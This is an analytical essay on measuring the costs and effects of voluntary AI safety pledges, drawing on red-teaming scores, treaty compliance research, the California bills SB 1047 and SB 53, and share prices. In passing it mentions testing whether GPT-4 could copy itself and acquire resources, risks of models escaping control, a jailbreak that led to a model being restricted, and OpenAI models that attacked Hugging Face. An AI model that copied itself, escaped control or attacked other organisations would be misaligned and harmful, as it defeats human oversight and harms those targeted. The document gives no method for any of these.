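The promise of red-teaming by outside experts is a good case for trying these methods because some companies had publicized such tests before they signed. OpenAI brought in outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In March 2023, it reported that more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 before release. They included the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

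On May 4, 2023, eleven weeks before the first companies signed, the White House announced a public test of AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference held that August. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to let participants attack their models, and Scale AI built the platform.

The complete table by Wang and colleagues lists eight signatories that had met the indicator for outside red-teaming by the end of 2024: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. The May announcement had named all of them except Cohere and Meta, which joined the event later. Judging by practice before signing, the promise to use outside testers therefore required little change from most of the companies that kept it. OpenAI's earlier trend suggests the same, though it covers only two models.

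Companies that signed later, or did not sign at all, provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Nvidia and Stability AI agreed to the DEF CON test four months before they signed the commitments, and Hugging Face agreed to it without signing them. Four of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 met the indicator, as did four of the eight that signed in September. But the two groups signed only two months apart, and both had signed more than a year before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed.

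The May announcement is also an imperfect baseline, because the White House was involved in both the event and the pledges. Some companies may have joined the event to please the same officials who wanted their signatures, in which case part of the event's cost should be counted as a cost of the pledge. This problem doesn't apply to OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which began in 2022.

The promise may have been more demanding in its details. The full text calls for outside experts to take part in testing "for all major public releases of new models within scope". It also calls for significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; the use of tools and control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and risks to society such as bias. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all five areas. One public event in Las Vegas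 would not have met this standard, so a company that later tested every major release in every area may have done much more than its earlier practice suggests. Scores for a single flagship model can't show whether any company tested all its major releases this way.

The groups differ more on testing by a company's own staff. Six of the seven July signatories met that indicator, but only one of the eight September signatories, Nvidia, did. The July group contains most of the largest developers, which had more dangerous models to test and more money to test them with. Wang and colleagues thought the July group's overall lead probably came from business practices that better fitted the commitments. If so, its higher scores are due more to which companies signed first than to the effect of signing.

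### Whether commitments change conduct or sort the willing

Political scientists have argued over the same problem with much better data. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. For example, the authorities must let an importer that owes money abroad obtain the foreign currency. Countries accept the article voluntarily and cannot withdraw. The obligation is legally binding, unlike an AI pledge, but the cases are similar because the IMF rarely punishes violations.

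Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries, controlling for economic conditions such as growth, currency reserves and swings in trade prices. She estimated that a country that had not accepted the Article VIII commitment had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 percent for a country in the same situation that had accepted it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions. It fell to about 2 points after five years and practically disappeared after six.

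Simmons attributed compliance to reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word, and a government that has only recently lifted its restrictions needs to win their trust. Countries also complied more when their neighbors did and when they had a strong rule of law. IMF pressure was a less likely cause, because countries that borrowed from the IMF restricted payments more often than others.

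von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, which cover 1967 to 1997, and came to a different conclusion. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and the others did so in 76 percent. But much of the change came before the commitment. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in about the last four years before signing. In those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF's own practice helps to explain this, since it usually urged countries to accept the article only after they had lifted most or all of their restrictions.

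Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but some causes don't appear in any data. A government that has come to believe in open markets is more likely to sign and also less likely to restrict payments. In an ordinary statistical analysis, the effect of that belief shows up as an effect of the treaty. To avoid this, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for restrictions among signatories, and one for restrictions among the rest. The method allows the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with those of restricting payments.

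For signatories, that correlation was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them considerably less likely to impose restrictions. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which was not statistically significant. After accounting for these factors, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect on whether countries imposed restrictions.

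Countries might also have lifted restrictions early because they intended to sign and wanted a good reputation afterwards. Some of the change before signing would then be an effect of the commitment. Von Stein thought this unlikely because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, and because future signatories had restricted payments less than other countries long before they signed. These reasons are good but indirect, and the same difficulty arises with the DEF CON test.

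Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a real problem but argued that a treaty can both select willing countries and change what they do. They also criticized von Stein's statistical method for relying on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. In their view, selection accounts for little of the difference between the two sets of results.

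Their theoretical point is sound, as an invented example shows. Of ten AI companies, four would have outsiders test their models even without a pledge. Those four sign a pledge to do so, and so do two others, which start testing only because they signed. The remaining four neither sign nor test. The pledge therefore changed what two of its six signatories did. A simple comparison would make it look completely effective, because all the signatories test and none of the other companies do, while someone who learns about the first four might conclude that it did nothing.

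The statistical disagreement is harder to settle, and the AI data could not support either method. Simmons and von Stein had about 3,100 yearly observations, while Wang and colleagues had 16 companies at one date. A second round of scores, for conduct up to June 2023, would help a great deal, as would scores for companies that never signed, such as Hugging Face and Midjourney. Researchers could still compile both from old documents, though they might wrongly conclude that a company ran no test when only the record is missing.

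In Simmons's treaty research, commitment mattered most for countries that had just changed their policy and might easily have reversed it. An AI pledge may also do more to protect a year-old safety practice than to start a new one or preserve an established one. The best evidence of this would be a company that kept an expensive practice after competition increased, while similar companies without a pledge dropped it.

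### Whether compliance is worth measuring

According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Lisa Martin argued in a chapter called "Against Compliance" that compliance is the wrong thing to measure when studying what effect international law has on states. The blog's reviewer accepted much of her criticism but was not ready to abandon the concept.

To illustrate Martin's case, suppose two companies promise to run at least 20 outside tests a year. The first goes from 2 tests to 15, breaking its promise but adding 13 tests. The second goes from 30 to 22, keeping its promise while running 8 fewer. The second company does better on a count of broken promises, although the first probably changed more because of the pledge and spent more on it.

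Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, granted that compliance and change in behavior can diverge in this way, but considered it an overcorrection to discard compliance. Rules exist to separate permitted conduct from forbidden conduct, so describing their influence requires some idea of where the line lies. She compared describing it without one to describing a rainstorm without the concepts of wet and dry. In the example, the requirement of 20 tests explains why the first company was still under pressure to do more and why the second felt free to cut back.

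Putnam also argued that what counts as compliance is not fixed when the parties sign. Even a clearly drafted rule needs interpretation, and people settle its meaning by applying it and arguing about it. This has happened with AI pledges. Google and its critics disagreed over whether a system card published after a public preview was late, and Wang and colleagues worked out their scoring criteria while resolving disagreements among themselves. A stricter reading can raise the cost of a pledge years after signing, even if its text stays the same.

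Compliance rates are also hard to calculate because it is unclear what total to divide by, as Simmons (1998) described in *Compliance with International Agreements*. A company that tests nine models and skips the tenth has complied 90 percent of the time if each model counts equally, but that figure is nearly meaningless if the tenth was the only dangerous one.

Measuring change in conduct avoids some of these problems but requires a baseline, which is hard to find. Compliance is at least partly observable, and a clear breach can be evidence about cost. A company that breaks a promise it understood and could have kept probably expected keeping it to cost more than breaking it.

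The managerial school would answer that most breaches come from ambiguous terms, lack of means or changed circumstances. Downs and colleagues replied with the example of the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ban on fortifying certain islands was vague because it did not define "fortification". But unclear wording could not explain why the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000 tons when the treaty limited carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000.

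The same check is possible for AI pledges. In the scores by Wang and colleagues, companies often did better on the vaguest promises. If ambiguity had caused most of the failures, they should have done worst on these. Companies averaged 55 percent on the four indicators for research on risks to society, which are among the vaguest, with phrases such as "advancing privacy", and 34 percent on the two much clearer indicators about rewards for reporting flaws. A vague promise is easier to keep because many different actions satisfy it, and the researchers deliberately applied a minimal standard where the wording was unclear. Ambiguity therefore probably raised the scores more than it lowered them.

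Lack of means is a better explanation for some of the smaller companies, which may not have had the staff to run a red-teaming program or document it. It can't explain the lowest score, which went to Apple, one of the richest companies. But Apple signed only five months before the scoring period ended, and it is known for keeping its work secret.

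## Inferring cost from opposition, refusal and share prices

Companies also reveal something about a pledge's cost before they have to act on it. A company that refuses to sign a pledge, weakens the draft, or lobbies against a law that repeats the pledge may expect a high effective cost. It knows its own plans better than outsiders do, and it has little reason to spend money and lose goodwill fighting a rule that wouldn't change those plans.

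Outright refusals are rare and often ambiguous. Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not the accord of September 2026. They may have objected to it or never been asked to sign. Delay can amount to a quiet refusal, as when several developers were slow to give Britain early access to their models.

Partial refusals are more informative than complete ones. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI's choice suggests that it expected the safety chapter to cost it less than the chapters on transparency and copyright.

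### What opposition to a law measures

A law can repeat a pledge word for word and still cost a company more, because it raises the cost of breaking the pledge. Suppose a company has promised to test its models. Keeping the promise costs $10 million in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that a test forces a delay, which raises the cost to $500 million. Breaking the promise would cost $20 million in lost trust, so the company would keep it in ordinary years and break it when a delay threatened. The pledge's effective cost is therefore 95 percent of $10 million plus 5 percent of $20 million, or $10.5 million a year.

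A law with the same wording as the pledge and a billion-dollar fine would make the company accept the delay. The effective cost would be $9.5 million plus $25 million, or $34.5 million. The company would have reason to spend up to $24 million a year opposing the law, which is the difference between the law's effective cost and the pledge's. An observer who took that figure as the pledge's cost would overstate it by a factor of more than two.

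A company that would always have kept the pledge loses nothing from the higher fine itself, though it may still object to extra paperwork or fear that a regulator will punish it by mistake. Opposition to a law with the same requirements is therefore evidence that the company expected to break the pledge in some situations, or that it distrusts the regulator.

### California's two bills

California offers the closest thing to a test, because its legislature twice tried to write parts of the pledges into law. Senator Scott Wiener, who authored both bills, said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The comparison below draws on an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

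| Subject | Earlier pledges | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a framework | Adopt safety protocols before training | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Testing | Test before release | Assess the model for critical harms before release | Publish summaries of any risk assessments |
| Dangerous models | Halt if risks exceed the company's own threshold | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
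| Outside review | Some testing by independent experts | Hire an independent auditor | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Maximum penalty | None | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Protected | Protected, except contractors |

Wiener's description was fair for safety plans and testing. But the Seoul promise lets each company set its own threshold for halting, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have added penalties. A company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have had to pay $100 million for a first offense and $300 million for a repeat.

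Anthropic's position on SB 1047 shows that opposition to a bill can be a poor measure of the cost of the promised conduct. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told lawmakers that the bill's safety protocols were similar in spirit to the frameworks that 16 companies had promised in Seoul to publish. It declined to support the bill even though it had applied its own framework to two product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies that could afford to train such models.

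Anthropic mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that it had found many ambiguities when applying its own policy to a first launch. It wanted companies to choose the content of their plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked lawmakers to drop a planned state agency and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

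Lawmakers adopted some of these amendments. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that compliance was probably feasible. Anthropic was not certain, however, and still had concerns about audits and court orders.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. In its letter to Wiener, it argued that national security belongs to the federal government, that separate state laws would create a patchwork, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It did not argue that testing would be expensive. OpenAI also wrote that the voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which is a signatory's own statement that the pledges required little change. However, because OpenAI was arguing against a new law, it had an interest in presenting the existing arrangements as a success.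 This probably led it to stress how useful they were more than how little they cost.

Other opponents made broader predictions. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters. In its letter, Meta also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. That complaint does bear on the pledges, because if nobody can define adequate testing well enough for a law, a promise to test adequately is also vague, and a company can keep it with little effort.

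Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a narrower bill, SB 53, followed a year later. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, writing that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It left the content of safety plans to the companies, created no agency to set standards for those plans and gave developers 15 days to report most incidents. Since Anthropic had asked for all of this in 2024, its stated objections to the earlier bill were probably sincere.

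The Assembly committee's list of SB 53's opponents includes trade associations but no major AI developer. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, the lack of time to correct mistakes, special whistleblower rules for one industry and the risk that reports would expose trade secrets. They also argued that the bill focused on large developers when small ones can build dangerous models too. An association speaks for many members, so readers can't tell from its letter which company asked for what.

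The lawmakers' changes are more useful evidence. In response to the opposition, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Opponents evidently expected these provisions to be expensive or risky. The audit requirement roughly matched the White House promise of testing by independent experts, so somebody in the industry resisted a binding version of a promise that leading companies had already made.

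### Why companies resist rules they could afford

Much of the resistance to SB 1047 was about liability, which no pledge had imposed. Meta objected that developers could be held responsible for how other people used their models, according to GovTech, and CCIA (2024) warned that the liability risk would stop companies from releasing large models openly. A developer could spend the promised amount on testing and still lose a lawsuit over a customer's misuse, so its fear of such a lawsuit is weak evidence of what testing costs.

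Conflicting state rules can also make a cheap duty expensive. If a report costs $500,000 to prepare and fifty states each require a different version, a developer pays $25 million for essentially one report. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, raised this problem in an August letter to Newsom. He asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53.

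OpenAI's proposal helps distinguish an objection to duplication from an objection to the duty itself. A company that objects only to duplication should accept any single rule of equal strength. The EU code comes close to equal strength, but the federal agreements were voluntary and did not require the government to publish its results. Under the proposal, California would have accepted a private arrangement in place of a public duty, so the proposal would have removed more than duplicate paperwork.

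A company could also oppose a bill because it distrusts the regulator that would interpret it, even if it accepts every duty the bill imposes. In July 2024, Anthropic worried that the proposed agency would have wide discretion and no experience of building advanced models, and that it might follow a political agenda.

Companies also exaggerate their objections to get better terms. In July, Anthropic called its list of amendments "substantial" and promised to support the bill only if lawmakers adopted all of them. In August, although lawmakers had not adopted many of them, it judged the bill probably worthwhile. The adopted amendments may have removed the most expensive provisions, but Anthropic's July position still overstated what it needed, so a cost estimate based on that position would have been too high.

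Silence is also hard to interpret. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers. The companies may have considered the protections cheap or thought that opposing them in public would be embarrassing.

### Forecasts and later costs

Even a sincere opponent relies on a forecast of cost, and forecasts of regulatory costs are often too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules, with estimates made after the rules took effect. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

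For the federal environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate. The wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules led to less change than expected. Regulators had misjudged what companies would do without the rule, and some companies had not fully complied.

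For example, a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. If 25 factories already met the standard and 15 ignored it, the true total is $60 million, even though the estimate of $1 million per factory was right. A low total can therefore mean that a rule changed little of what factories did, even if compliance was expensive for those that had to change.

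Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. Their unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, and unanticipated innovation was an important reason. AI testing may also cost less than forecast if developers automate it, since the pledges and SB 53 let them choose their methods.

Harrington and colleagues mainly studied regulators' forecasts, so their results don't show how much companies exaggerate when they lobby. Companies presumably exaggerate more than regulators, because they benefit from high estimates. Nobody can check the predictions about SB 1047, since it never took effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and leading developers have continued to release models in California, but the law is too mild to test the warnings about SB 1047.

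### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies began asking for stricter limits than they had promised to observe voluntarily. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development on September 12, even at a cost. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals depended on them acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

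The accord they signed with President Trump on September 29 included no such slowdown and gave the government no power over a release. Duball described it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a draft law in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The draft had an equivalent of the accord's outside audit. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine laboratories and their models. Laboratories could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, whereas the accord has auditors report to a committee of the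 company's board.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes safety advocates as "viscerally angry" about the draft, which Anthropic said it would revise. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already is, and that Anthropic's business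 interests outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthropic's experience in June gave it a reason to want a high threshold. The narrow jailbreak that led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5 would probably not have met the draft's standard. If the draft had also prevented officials from using export controls for the same purpose, it would have reduced the risk of another shutdown, and so perhaps the effective cost of early access. But Anthropic had held a similar view long before the shutdown. In July 2024 it proposed that enforcement before harm occurs be limited to false statements, missing or unimplemented safety plans, and "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

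A draft bill is also an opening offer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas in legislative form, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill shows what they are asking for, and that even an incomplete draft can anchor later negotiations. The draft is therefore better evidence that Anthropic would accept its terms than that it would accept nothing more burdensome.

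Other companies also bargained over state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's in June 2026 covered overriding state laws in much more detail than measuring risk or appointing assessors. A company may accept a fairly expensive federal duty if doing so removes several state duties at once, so its support shows only that it values the exchange as a whole.

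Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went much further than the accord or the leaked draft. He called for compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic already ran a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

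Anthropic's existing 14-day wait allows a rough comparison of costs. If the proposed wait works in the same way, a 60-day rule would add 46 days for Anthropic and a 90-day rule would add 76, while a rival with no existing wait would be delayed by the full 60 or 90 days. The extra time would still be expensive for Anthropic, so the proposal is some evidence that it would accept a delay if its competitors had to accept a longer one.

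The proposal would be stronger evidence if Congress were about to adopt it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and according to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". If a law would cost a company $2 billion and its support raises the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, the expected cost of that support is $20 million. The company may gain more than that in public goodwill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the expected cost of supporting strict legislation may soon rise, although Trump could still veto a bill.

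### Why a company may support an expensive rule

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. For example, a safety rule costs a market leader $50 million a year and a smaller rival $40 million. The rival is less able to afford it and delays its next model, which brings the leader $80 million in extra profit. The leader gains $30 million overall and supports the rule, even though it pays more to comply than its rival does.

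OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 fits this pattern, but it also fits others. In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

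OpenAI said that its own stronger safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, an executive at another AI company, as saying that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies. OpenAI had made a similar point about burdens in its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs" but that young companies often cannot.

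The moat argument is weaker for SB 53 because most of its duties currently apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Stronger monitoring rules would add little to a small start-up's costs unless lawmakers also lowered that threshold. Large competitors that had spent less on monitoring would bear most of the new cost.

OpenAI had already paid for much of what it wanted to make compulsory, so its support is consistent with the rule having a high nominal cost but a low effective cost for OpenAI. Concern about safety could also explain its support, and Kimura thought the protections might be necessary as well as commercially useful. OpenAI had not said whether it would continue the monitoring if California refused.

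Anthropic gave another reason for supporting SB 53, a rule it already followed. It wrote in 2025 that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to reduce their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. If a company supports a law for this reason, that suggests its own practice costs it little now but that it worries the cost will rise.

### Costly signals

A company can talk about safety without being committed to it, so observers look for actions that a less committed company would not take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions credible. It can sink costs by spending money that it will not get back whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will lose it support at home if it backs down.

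A government that ties its hands incurs a cost only if it breaks its word, whereas it bears a sunk cost either way. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, which his model could not explain.

A voluntary pledge ties a company's hands only to the extent of its breach cost, and only loosely if the company can rewrite it.

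An action is evidence of commitment only if it would cost an uncommitted company more than the company would gain. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to any developer. A developer that already has a large testing staff can meet a strict standard for $10 million, while one without such a staff would have to spend $80 million. Only the developer with the staff will sign, so observers can tell the two apart. If vague wording lets the developer without the staff comply for $5 million, both will sign, and observers can't distinguish them by their signatures.

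A report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four kinds of cost:

1. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a promise to test models.
2. Sunk costs fall at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
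3. Installment costs continue into the future, as with regular verification of a system or accounting for the use of AI chips.
4. Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the company can recover them over time, as when it invests in models that are easier to interpret and later benefits from understanding them.

Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sacrifice because the effective cost may eventually fall to zero. Installment costs are harder to fake for long, although a company can stop paying them once attention shifts.

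OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which took time to produce and exposed the model's faults to criticism. But the CSET report judged that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed this signal by encouraging competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until the public could already use similarly capable products, and the report treated this as a more convincing sign of restraint because the company gave up early users and revenue. However, outsiders could not tell whether Claude would have been ready for a large public launch much earlier. Toner was then a member of OpenAI's board, so her criticism of the company was against her institution's interest.

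In a more recent example, from August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller work continued. Lost training time is a real cost. But according to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a cynical reading, in which OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly capable and then take credit for slowing them down. If the publicity was worth more than the lost time, a company without a commitment would have done the same. Huamani and Chan reported that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That decision might have been very expensive, but a company can have many reasons for delaying a share offering.

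### Event studies

Share prices offer a way of estimating cost that does not rely on anything a company says. If investors learn that a company has made an expensive promise, they should pay less for its shares. An event study measures this by comparing the return on the day of the news with the return that the wider market would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

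Researchers estimate a and b from the months before the event, where b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5 percent on the day a company signs a pledge. The predicted return is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6 percent. If the share falls by 0.4 percent, the abnormal return is −1 percent, equivalent to a loss of $20 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Researchers then check whether a movement of that size is unusual for the share, and often average results across many companies to reduce the effect of unrelated news.

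Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives and shareholder wealth*, used this method on companies that joined Climate Leaders, a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency program whose members promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. The companies' shares had significantly negative abnormal returns when they announced they were joining. The fall was larger for fast-growing companies and for those with weak corporate governance. Share prices did not react significantly when companies joined Ceres, a network with more general environmental commitments.

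So investors seem to have expected the more specific promise to cost more. But the abnormal return reflects everything they inferred from the announcement, including any benefits. They may have concluded that managers would put their own preferences ahead of profit in other decisions too, which would fit the larger fall at badly governed companies. In that case, part of the loss did not come from the expected cost of cutting emissions.

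No event study of AI safety pledges appears to exist, and a useful one would be hard to carry out. Of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments on July 21, 2023, only Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had publicly traded shares. Alphabet and Microsoft published their quarterly results four days later, so a week of price changes would also include the reaction to those results. The four companies also make up a large part of the stock market. If the pledge lowered all their prices, it would lower the market's return too, and comparing their returns with the market's would hide part of the effect.

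The accord of September 2026 presents similar difficulties. According to Duball, The New York Times reported around the same time that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity. Investors may also have expected the accord to delay binding legislation, in which case share prices could have risen even if the promised audits were expensive. OpenAI had no traded shares. Anthropic did not price its own until November 18, so when Amodei published his plan that month, there was too little price history to estimate a and b reliably.

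Newsom's veto of SB 1047 looks like a better event to study, because it blocked a law without adding a promise. But investors had partly expected it. If they put the chance of a veto at 70 percent and thought the law would cost a company $1 billion, the veto would have added only $300 million to the company's value. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a rise of 0.02 percent.

Movements that small are hard to distinguish from ordinary trading. If the daily abnormal return of a $2 trillion company typically varies by 1.5 percent, its value moves by about $30 billion for reasons unrelated to the pledge. A pledge that cost $300 million would have an effect one hundredth as large, and researchers would need about 40,000 independent announcements to detect it reliably. A finding of no abnormal return would therefore rule out only a pledge that investors expected to cost many billions of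 dollars.
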